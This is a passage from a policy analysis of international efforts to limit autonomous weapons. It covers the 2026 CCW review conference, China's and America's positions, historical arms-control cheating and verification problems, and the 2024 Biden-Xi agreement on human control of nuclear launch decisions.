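China abstained on each of the resolutions as they became more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report, and in 2024 it arranged informal consultations in New York. The 2025 text asked CCW members to finish the expert group's elements "with a view to future negotiations" (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The 2026 text called on them to "advance to negotiations" (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*,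 2026).

The United States switched sides after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The stronger text may have been part of the reason, but probably not all of it. In 2025 the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which mainly arranged informal discussions in Geneva. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, and China neither opposed it nor abstained.

China's abstentions on the autonomous weapons resolutions suggest that it has reservations about this subject in particular, and they don't show that it secretly supports a treaty. In 2023 it voted for resolutions promoting the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs, although it belongs to neither, while the United States abstained on both. China is evidently willing to praise a treaty it hasn't joined, and voting for the autonomous weapons resolutions would have committed it to just as little.

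Fear of a rival probably affects some votes, but the rival isn't always China. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine among that year's abstainers. Ukraine was fighting Russia, and the others had reason to fear it. Poland was the only one of the six that still abstained in the full Assembly's 2025 vote.

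### The November 2026 review conference

CCW members hold a review conference about every five years. At the latest one, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, they had to decide what the expert group should do next. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations.

There were three main proposals. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031.

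Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots announced that 98 states supported a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That would have been enough to start negotiations in a body that decides by majority, but the CCW requires consensus.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives an hour-by-hour account of how the plan for a protocol failed on the last night. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he isn't neutral. The treaty's supporters first gave up the word "protocol" and settled for an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. they proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m. the diplomats had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate"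 and deleted the prohibitions and restrictions.

The final decision gives the expert group two more years to write an instrument by consensus, but leaves open whether it will be binding. The group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, when it is also supposed to recommend whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The new task is a small advance on the previous one, which was only to draft elements for an instrument. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the decision a significant step forward, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

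The conference also endorsed the September elements, which are modest. Under these elements, states would keep autonomous weapons within a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the area and duration of operations, and ensure that people can switch the weapons off where feasible. They would also guard against biased data and against operators who trust machines too much. The Pentagon's directive already covers most of this, so the United States could accept a protocol based on the elements without changing much.

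That weakens the claim that any binding treaty would give China an advantage. It also gives the United States an argument against a treaty, because one that requires little more than existing policy might not be worth years of negotiation. The ICRC complained that the elements mostly restate general principles and omit a widely supported ban on unpredictable weapons.

### Who objected, and did anyone mention China?

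The conference's final document doesn't name the states that objected or give their reasons. News reports and campaigners point to Russia and the United States. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that advocacy groups blamed Russia most. An extract from the Swiss news service Swissinfo in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) names the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

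None of these accounts names China as blocking the mandate. That is fairly good evidence that China didn't lead the opposition, since campaigners had no reason to protect it. But under the consensus rule, one state's objection is enough to block a proposal. If Chinese diplomats disliked this one and knew that Russia would reject it, they could say nothing and still get the result they wanted, so their silence wouldn't show that China would accept a treaty.

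Opponents didn't cite China in their public reasons either. Neither the American statement before the 2023 vote nor Russia's explanations in 2023 and 2024 mentioned it. Russia came closest to a security argument when it referred to countries' "legitimate defence interests". The American reasons reported from the November 2026 working paper concern flexibility, quick implementation and the protection of civilians, not the risk that a rival would cheat. The last night's talks were private, so a diplomat could have raised China there.

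Officials who invoke competitors at home may have good reason to use different arguments in Geneva. If an American diplomat opposed a treaty by saying China would ignore it, the Chinese delegation could reply that it has proposed a ban and the United States hasn't. The legal and humanitarian arguments are also more likely to persuade other countries, most of which aren't competing with China.

Japan has come closer to the race argument. In a 2024 submission to the UN, its government argued that in a severe security environment, rules will work only if states make them by consensus and all relevant countries take part, including those with advanced technology. The submission didn't name China, but readers would think of it. 日本時事新聞 makes the concern explicit in its own commentary, arguing that if China, Russia, North Korea and the United States stayed out of a protocol, Japan would have to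 obey it while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated.

### Voluntary declarations

American officials often recommend voluntary rules as an alternative to a treaty, so it matters which countries have accepted them. The main rules come from the US government and from the international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI, to have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Almost 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

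China joined the United States and dozens of other countries in endorsing a general "call to action" at the 2023 summit. At the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more specific "blueprint for action".

The third summit was in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its declaration, and that the United States and China both declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. He said Russia and China were moving fast, but unlike most people who make that point, he thought this made it more urgent to agree on responsible use, as well as to develop the technology.

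China's record on voluntary declarations is worse than its record at the General Assembly. The declarations aren't legally binding, so the risk that others might cheat is a weak reason to refuse them. China may have rejected the American declaration because a rival wrote it, but that doesn't explain why it turned down the Seoul blueprint after accepting the earlier call to action. The American record has also deteriorated, and the United States has a weaker case for preferring voluntary rules to binding ones now that it has stopped accepting the voluntary ones.

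### Cover or opening?

China's position could be diplomatic cover, a way to look responsible while its engineers build the weapons. The five criteria would ban almost nothing, and a ban on use would not stop China from developing or producing the weapons. On this reading, China can safely recommend both because it knows the United States and Russia will refuse. The PLA's interest in swarms and target recognition fits this reading, as does China's refusal to endorse the Seoul blueprint.

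Alternatively, China could be open to a broader ban than it has proposed, though nobody has tested this. Chinese military writers have described the United States as ahead in AI and warned of accidental war, and both are reasons to want limits. China has held to the idea of a ban for eight years, and a narrow first offer is normal in a negotiation. On this reading, the five criteria are a starting point that other states could try to widen.

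Most of the evidence fits both a government looking for diplomatic cover and a cautious one that wants a treaty on its own terms. Either would abstain at the UN. The strongest evidence for cover is China's criteria, which would ban a weapon only if it were both indiscriminate and impossible to stop. It is hard to see what a sincere negotiator would gain by requiring both. China seems somewhat more likely to be looking for cover today, but that doesn't show how it would respond to a serious offer.

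Diplomats could learn more by asking China to prohibit any weapon that nobody can stop, even if it attacks only certain targets, or to drop the condition that a weapon must learn by itself to be banned. China's answer on small drones that hunt people would be especially informative, because banning them would limit weapons that someone might actually want. If China refused all these changes, the case that its position is cover would be much stronger.

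The United States could run this test at little risk or expense. It could support negotiations, see how China responded, and still block the final text. Even if a protocol passed, it would bind only the states that joined. The UN estimates that ten days of expert meetings cost $348,700.

Once negotiations had produced a detailed draft, other countries could adopt it in another forum without the United States, whose allies might then press it to join. This gives American officials who think any treaty would be harmful a reason to stop the process early. But if they do, China does not have to choose between accepting a real limit and rejecting one in public.

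### A treaty without the major powers

Løvold concludes that states wanting a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the CCW. They could negotiate through the General Assembly or hold their own conference.

The results of such treaties vary. The landmine treaty has well over a hundred members, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty banning nuclear weapons had only 74 members by October 2025, and none of them had nuclear weapons. Like mines and unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous drones will probably be cheap enough for dozens of armies to buy, so a treaty could restrain many countries that might otherwise use them, even if it didn't restrain the countries that make the best ones.

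A treaty could also reduce China's exports, even if China didn't sign it. Egypt and Pakistan have both bought armed Chinese drones, and both pressed for progress on a treaty in 2026. Egypt told the First Committee that negotiations should have a fixed deadline, and Pakistan told the review conference that its decision would make or break the convention's credibility. If they joined a treaty that banned drones that hunt people, China would lose them as potential customers for those drones.

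A treaty that neither the United States nor China joined wouldn't bind either of them in a war over Taiwan. So the race argument is a reason for the United States not to join, but a poor reason to stop other countries from negotiating.

American allies are the main complication. If Japan joined a treaty, it might refuse to let American forces keep prohibited weapons at bases on its territory. China relies much less on foreign bases, so it wouldn't face the same problem. American diplomats could ask for an exception for joint operations, like the one in the cluster bomb treaty, but campaigners would probably oppose it.

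Members can also leave a treaty when they feel threatened. By 2025 several countries had announced plans to withdraw from the landmine treaty, among them Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which all border Russia. They had accepted the ban for years even though Russia hadn't joined it, and changed their minds after Russia invaded Ukraine.

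## Does past treaty cheating show that limits would bind only one side?

The Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 ban on biological weapons for at least 17 years while the United States obeyed it, so a limit can bind only one side. Russia later also cheated on a missile treaty. But nobody had the right to inspect Soviet laboratories, and Russia seems to have started work on its missile after treaty inspections ended. Other limits have mostly held, including one on a weapon that China was already selling.

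### The Soviet biological programme

The United States gave up biological weapons in November 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. Britain proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains that American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a right to inspect sites from the British draft.

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their own programme. The programme grew to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists puts the workforce at 25,000 to 32,000 people. The Soviet Union was in breach from 1975, when the convention took effect.

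In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet laboratory decisively exposed the programme by defecting to Britain and describing the work. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow about it as many as 15 times, but Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, under American pressure. As of 2014, three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

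The Soviet Union tested 13 biological agents and ways of delivering them, but its sprayers and bomblets couldn't reach any part of the United States except Alaska. The likely targets were in Europe and China. The United States gave up little by joining the treaty, because it had already renounced these weapons and still had nuclear ones. But American and allied troops in Europe faced a danger of unknown size, which made it harder to prepare vaccines and treatments.

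After 1969, American officials also foolishly used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that this didn't influence the Soviet decision to cheat. It could have, though, because a country that believes its rival is cheating has a reason to cheat as well.

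This precedent is worrying because autonomous weapons can be as hard to tell from permitted weapons as a weapons laboratory is from a vaccine laboratory.

### Russia's banned missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed almost 2,700 of them. The Acronym Institute counts 1,391 inspections between 1988 and 2001. The right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

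Russia probably began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* describes how Russia disguised the tests. The INF Treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile one. Either kind of test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

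The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and has considered Russia in violation of the INF Treaty since 2014. Russia denied any wrongdoing and acknowledged the missile only after the United States published its name. By late 2018 Russia had fielded several battalions of the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Ukraine has since accused Russia of firing the missile at Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025).

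American intelligence therefore detected the violation without inspectors, but this didn't stop Russia from gaining a relatively cheap missile that is hard to find and destroy. The United States went several years without a land-based equivalent, although the treaty let it keep similar missiles on ships and aircraft.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The INF Treaty Officially Died Today* criticises the American withdrawal for giving up legal and political pressure on Russia, but that pressure had already failed for five years. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington typically keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, and the INF case fits that complaint well.

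Russia's cheating apparently began after the inspectors left. Keeping them there might have made it harder but wouldn't necessarily have prevented it, because Russia could have tried to hide the work at sites they had no right to visit.

### Overweight warships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the construction of battleships and aircraft carriers and capped cruisers at 10,000 tons each (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Washington Naval Treaty*). The treaty had no inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains that spies and newspapers could count large warships, which took years to build and were almost impossible to hide. A small excess in tonnage could go unnoticed, but the British Admiralty expected to hear about a large one.

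Italy and Japan both built cruisers that were heavier than they admitted. This made their ships somewhat stronger but did not transform their navies, and the complying navies lost little. If ten cruisers are each 10% overweight, the cheater gains roughly one extra cruiser's worth of armour and guns.

The naval limits collapsed mainly because countries left them openly. Japan and Italy didn't sign the next treaty, in 1936. That treaty had "escalator clauses", which let members exceed the limits if an outsider did, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019). Members could therefore respond legally, although a new battleship would still take years to build.

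### Blinding lasers

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the closest precedent for a limit on autonomous weapons, because China and the United States were both close to producing such lasers. That spring, the Chinese state arms company Norinco exhibited a portable laser, the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. According to the sales leaflet quoted in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), one of the laser's major uses was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers.

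The US Army had a rifle-mounted laser that could burn out a person's retina from 3,000 feet. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports that the army approved a contract for 50 prototypes on 31 August 1995 and planned to buy about 2,500.

The United States was the only country at the January preparatory talks that opposed having a protocol at all. China had expressed no view on it. On 1 September, one day after approving the laser contract, the Pentagon announced that it would support a ban on lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently.

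China said on 26 September that it was ready to negotiate. It objected that a German compromise was too weak because the compromise wouldn't have covered a soldier who blinded someone without orders. The Pentagon stopped its rifle laser on 5 October, and the conference adopted the protocol eight days later. China agreed to be bound by it in November 1998, as VERA Files' *China outlaws of the sea* notes, while the United States did so only in 2009.

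Countries gave up fairly little by accepting the ban, however. Human Rights Watch interviewed people who worked on the American lasers and concluded that the weapons had very limited military value. The United States had spent more than $400 million on them without fully fielding one. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, add that the protocol still allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Ten countries wanted to ban production too, but the protocol doesn't do so because four countries objected that a production ban would require verification.

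There is some doubt about China's compliance. In December 2015 the PLA's newspaper described some of the army's equipment as blinding laser weapons, which would be hard to reconcile with the protocol if they were designed to blind permanently. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding a crew with a green laser, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Philippine Coast Guard accuses Chinese ship of using laser light* (2023). SeaLight's *Gray Zone Tactics Playbook* lists Chinese use of such lasers against American and Australian aircraft since at least 2018. Temporary blinding is dangerous but doesn't breach the protocol. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) warned that armies could label a blinding laser a dazzler and still use it to blind people.

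There seems to be no confirmed case of Chinese forces permanently blinding anyone with a laser. China joined the ban on blinding lasers when it was selling them, and it has apparently kept the main rule while aggressively using the lasers the ban permits. A limit on autonomy might well have the same result. China could keep a person formally in control of its drones while giving that person very little to decide.

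### Poison gas and nuclear tests

Poison gas is more useful in battle than a blinding laser. Even the threat of it makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which restrict their breathing, sight and aim. Scharre and Lamberth think most armies still avoid it because it causes great suffering and because an enemy could retaliate with gas. The exceptions support their point about retaliation. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas but didn't use it against powers that could retaliate with it, and Bashar al-Assad used it in Syria against people who couldn't.

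Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that Assad's gas attacks did not lead many other countries to start using gas in war. One country's cheating therefore doesn't always lead others to abandon a limit.

In 1997 China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possession of chemical weapons and provides for inspections. The State Department has said it can't certify that China fully complies, because of Chinese research on toxins and drugs that could have military uses. The research is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that China has a weapons programme.

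China may have given up more than the United States by stopping nuclear tests. It held its last announced test in July 1996, bringing its total to 45, and signed the test-ban treaty that September. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, so it had far more data for designing warheads. Neither country has ratified the treaty, which has never taken effect, and both have described their restraint as a voluntary moratorium.

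In February 2026, American officials accused China of conducting a small secret nuclear test in June 2020. China denied it. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, but it might miss smaller ones. China has probably obeyed the ban on tests large enough to detect reliably, but outsiders can't be certain about smaller tests.

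### What the precedents support

| Limit | Could others check it? | What the cheater gained | What the complying side lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Hardly at all | A secret arsenal for war in Europe or Asia | The chance to prepare defences |
| INF missiles, 1987 | Yes, with inspectors until 2001 and by intelligence after that | Battalions of mobile missiles | Several years without an equivalent on land |
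| Warships, 1922 | Yes for numbers, not for exact weight | Slightly stronger cruisers | Little |

These cases suggest that a government is most likely to get away with cheating if the banned weapon is valuable and easy to hide, which is a worry because autonomous drones could be both. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) compares three kinds of nuclear treaty and finds that weaker earlier inspection systems failed significantly, but that the strongest widely used system for each kind has had no known major failure.

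The known cases don't establish how often countries cheat, because people remember famous violations and undetected cheating isn't recorded. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 128 arms control treaties and found that nearly 40% had no oversight of any kind. A lack of recorded violations under one of those treaties may only mean that nobody checked for them.

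The violations in the table also don't establish that China would cheat, because the Soviet Union, Russia, Italy and Japan committed them. China's own record raises reasonable doubts but includes no proven breach on that scale. China has also made few promises that required it to give up much, so its record is weak evidence that it would keep one that did.

Treaty limits can also fail without cheating. The European countries that recently left the landmine treaty gave six months' notice, but the limit still failed when they felt most threatened. A treaty on autonomous weapons could fail the same way before a war over Taiwan, and the United States might be the country that leaves.

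### Why countries refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that would help the inspecting country win a war. An agreement has to allow enough inspection to deter cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected country, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

Suppose a secret drone programme costs a country 1 unit a year, has a 20% chance of succeeding each year, and would be worth 30 units if it succeeded. Before counting any damage to the agreement, a year of cheating is worth 5 units on average (0.2 × 30 − 1). The agreement is worth 10 units to the country, which loses that value if the programme succeeds and everyone sees the new drones, or if inspectors discover the programme first. If inspectors have a chance *d* of discovering a programme that hasn't yet succeeded,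 the average loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*d*). Cheating stops being worthwhile once *d* reaches 37.5%.

If the programme has a 30% chance of success, a year of cheating is worth 8, and inspectors need about a 71% chance of discovering it. Now suppose the most thorough inspections the country can safely allow would catch cheating 50% of the time. The two sides can make the first agreement but not the second. (Coe and Vaynman's full model also gives less weight to gains in the distant future.)

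Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction by the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but he obstructed inspectors because he feared they would help the United States overthrow him. His fear was reasonable, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American leaders took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. They could make the same mistake with China, which would have good reasons to keep American inspectors away from its drones even if it were complying with the limits.

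Countries have sometimes managed to verify arms limits without exposing their secrets. Satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile silos without visiting them. For the INF Treaty, American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in America's most sensitive factories. They settled on more limited visits and a sensor at one Soviet factory that could detect whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

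Arms control agreements depend on politics as well as verification techniques. Tefera and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Vaynman argues in a later book that a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to reach an agreement. The present lack of trust may therefore not last, though nobody can decide when it will end.

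### One drone, two versions of its software

A limit on autonomy is an especially hard case for this theory. A factory sensor can measure a missile, but it can't detect whether a drone needs an operator's approval to attack. China could show inspectors 10,000 drones whose software requires that approval and keep a second version of the software, without the requirement, at headquarters. The inspectors could examine every drone and find nothing wrong. If war began, technicians could install the second version in a few hours.

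In the example above, this would raise the cheater's chance of success and lower the inspectors' chance of catching it. Inspections would also be more dangerous to allow, because someone who can read a drone's targeting software can test thousands of decoys against it and learn which ones fool it. Civilian companies use similar software, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that states don't want arms control to restrict valuable civilian technology.

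The cheater would still need to test its software, because untested software may not work. To trust the second version, the PLA would have to fly large groups of drones without radio links and see what they attacked. Satellites and other sensors might detect some of those trials. China could do more of the testing in simulation, but its commanders would then be relying on a less proven weapon.

### Logs, rules on use and inquiries

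One proposed answer is to make weapons keep the unforgeable records that the US commission on AI suggested. In a simple design, the weapon would save its sensor images, its software version and the operator's approval each time it attacked. A computer would turn each record into a short code, called a hash, that also depends on the code before it. The army would regularly send the latest code to a neutral body. If anyone later altered a record, the codes would no longer match. The neutral body would need to see the records only if there was a dispute.

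This would protect secrets much better than letting inspectors read the software, but it works worst for the drone that people argue about most, one that has lost its radio link. That drone can't send its record, and it destroys its memory when it explodes. A country could also build extra drones that keep no records. Even an accurate log can prove only that someone pressed a button, not that the person looked at the target first. The neutral body would be another weakness if either side suspected it of working for the other.

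A second approach limits how armies use autonomous weapons without restricting possession, which avoids the need to inspect stockpiles in peacetime. Scharre and Lamberth list several agreements that work without formal inspections, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on using gas. Each side watches the other's conduct in war and can retaliate if it sees a violation.

But doctors can recognise gas injuries, whereas investigators may be unable to tell from a drone's wreck whether a person chose its target. Complete bans on particular weapons have also generally lasted better than rules about which targets a weapon may attack. Early twentieth-century rules allowed submarines and bombers to attack only some targets, and countries abandoned those limits once they were at war. A rule that autonomous drones may attack vehicles but not people could fail in the same way. Stuart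 Russell has discussed a compromise that would ban only small weapons designed to kill people. This would be simpler, but armies could still use the tank-hunting drones that matter more in the American debate.

A third proposal is to investigate any suspicious attack. American and Soviet negotiators set up joint commissions to discuss possible violations, beginning with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A similar commission could ask a country to hand over an attack's records within, say, 30 days. However, Russia answered American questions about its missile with denials for five years, and demanded to know how the United States had detected it.

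Outsiders can't easily verify target checks themselves. They could identify the missile that hit the school in Minab, a Tomahawk according to Tefera and colleagues, but they would need the Pentagon's records to establish how carefully anyone had checked the target.

An inquiry would be more useful if weapons kept secure logs, because a country's refusal to hand over the logs would give the other side a reason to suspend the limit. But an inquiry can begin only after an attack. If that attack started a war over Taiwan, the right to respond in kind would help the United States only if it had already developed and tested similar drones, which a limit only on their use would allow.

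## Why could the United States and China agree on human control over nuclear weapons?

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before. They could agree without inspecting the computers that control each other's nuclear weapons, which would have revealed closely guarded secrets, because neither had much to gain from breaking the promise. They would have much more to gain from breaking a similar promise about autonomous drones.

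### Three accounts of one meeting

Biden and Xi signed no joint document, so the evidence is each government's own account. According to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two presidents affirmed the need to address the risks of AI, to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

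The Chinese foreign ministry's first account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the nuclear sentence in almost the same words but leaves out AI risks and military AI. Its second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), came out a few hours later and includes all three points, so the omission was probably a matter of emphasis. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that the first account put the nuclear sentence at the end of its main text, which may reflect Chinese reluctance.

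### The steps before Lima

The United States made the promise before China did. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France told other members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control over their nuclear decisions. That October, the Biden administration promised in its review of nuclear policy to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The US commission on AI had recommended such a public pledge in 2021.

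Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology. But the two countries supported each other's UN resolutions on AI that year.

Nuclear weapons were a harder subject. China suspended arms control talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. In September China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which a reporter in Lima described as ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan wouldn't explain why China had since changed its position. Chinese leaders may have found it easier to accept one sentence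 agreed directly with the American president than a long document from a summit of dozens of countries.

### Why neither side needed inspectors

Suppose each country can keep or drop a ban on letting computers launch nuclear weapons. The table shows what each outcome might be worth to the United States.

| | China keeps the limit | China drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps the limit | 4 | 2 |
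| United States drops the limit | 3 | 1 |

If China secretly automates its launches, the United States is worse off, because a Chinese computer might start a war by mistake. Automating American launches would leave that danger in place and add a second computer that could make the same mistake. The United States' payoff is therefore 1 higher if it keeps the limit, whatever China does. American officials don't need any confidence that China will comply, whereas in the Stag Hunt they needed to be 67% confident.

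A promise is still useful because each country gains 2 when the other keeps the limit. The promise may reassure both sides a little, and neither loses anything if the reassurance turns out to be false.

These numbers are based on the assumption that automation brings little military benefit. The size of that benefit depends on whether a country's nuclear forces can survive an attack. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States. A president who expected to lose every nuclear weapon in that time might want a machine that could fire back at once. But American missile submarines at sea are very hard to find, so they could retaliate hours or days later. China has fewer such submarines, but it also has missiles on trucks that it can move and hide.

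Soviet leaders had a stronger motive to automate, because they feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could give an order. In the 1980s they built a system called Perimeter so that someone could still retaliate. They reportedly considered making it fully automatic, but left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

An accidental launch could kill millions of people and bring nuclear retaliation. Engineers would also struggle to make a launch computer reliable, because nobody has data from a nuclear war between two armed powers to train or test it on. Chinese military writers had already warned that AI could start a war by mistake.

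The race argument failed for nuclear weapons because its second premise, that autonomy gives a real military advantage, did not hold. The United States therefore had no reason to copy China, even if it distrusted China completely.

### How far the reasons apply to drones

These reasons are weaker for a drone that hunts tanks after jamming has cut its radio link. Autonomy could give its owner a real advantage, because without it the drone may be lost and the tank spared. A mistake might kill a family or an allied patrol, but it wouldn't destroy a country, so commanders may accept the risk. American forces near Taiwan are also easier to destroy than submarines. Chinese missiles could hit airfields and ships in the first hours of a war, so a side that waited might have much less left to fight with.

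The reasoning does apply to some conventional decisions. Neither country would gain much by letting software decide to start a war over Taiwan, or to bomb the other's territory in response to an attack. Leaders can take time over those decisions if enough of their forces would survive an attack. Spreading aircraft across more bases and building stronger shelters would therefore reduce the pressure to automate, much as submarines do for nuclear weapons.

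### What the presidents left out

The Lima statement doesn't define human control or provide for inspections. It also doesn't cover AI that warns of an attack, plans a response or chooses nuclear targets. Suppose warning software shows 200 incoming missiles, planning software recommends a response, and a president has six minutes to approve it. If the president approves, a person has made the decision, even if there were no missiles. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov recognised a false alarm from this kind of warning system.

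The American promise of 2022 was broader, because it covered actions that inform a president's decision as well as those that carry it out. The difference may become more important. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is developing the ability to launch its missiles on warning, before the first enemy warhead lands. Chinese leaders would then have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real, and might rely more on software to interpret it.

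For conventional weapons, the presidents asked only for prudence. But nuclear and conventional weapons may be hard to separate in a war. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. An American drone sent to find and destroy missile launchers could hit a nuclear one, even if no American had decided to attack China's nuclear forces. Chinese leaders might not believe the strike was unintended.

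### A promise that cost little

A sceptic can argue that both presidents promised not to do something neither wanted to do. Sullivan came close to conceding this when he told reporters he didn't believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI.

The Lima statement is therefore weak evidence about whether China would keep a promise that required it to give something up. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that China would honour a limit on autonomous drones. Suppose also that China was 90% likely to agree to the statement if it would honour such a limit, and 80% likely if it would cheat. China's agreement then raises the analyst's estimate only to about 43%.

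China's earlier reluctance does little to change this. China was probably reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons with a country that has several times as many, rather than reluctant to give up automated launches.

Sullivan defended the statement by saying "you need to start somewhere". He saw a long-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on almost anything about nuclear weapons or AI. Even a promise that was easy to make can make a later change of policy harder. An officer in either country who wants to automate launches ten years from now will have to explain why the president was wrong to rule it out. The statement also disproves one strong version of the race argument, the claim that Washington and Beijing can't agree on any limit unless they can verify it.

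### From Biden to Trump

Biden had two months left in office, and Sullivan admitted that he had no assurance from Donald Trump's team that it would carry out the agreement. In December 2024 Congress used the 2025 defence act to make it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's text for the 2027 act would go further and prohibit the use of AI to decide on a launch, but the Arms Control Association notes that it would not prohibit the use of AI to choose nuclear targets.

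Trump and Xi do not appear to have repeated the Lima sentence in any public text. Their May 2026 summit in Beijing led to few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). Trump afterwards described a conversation about nuclear arms control as only the beginning, but the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reports that the White House account was mostly about economic ties.

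AI became a bigger subject in September, when officials discussed it alongside trade just before Xi's visit to Washington, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. At the summit, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead in the AI race, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

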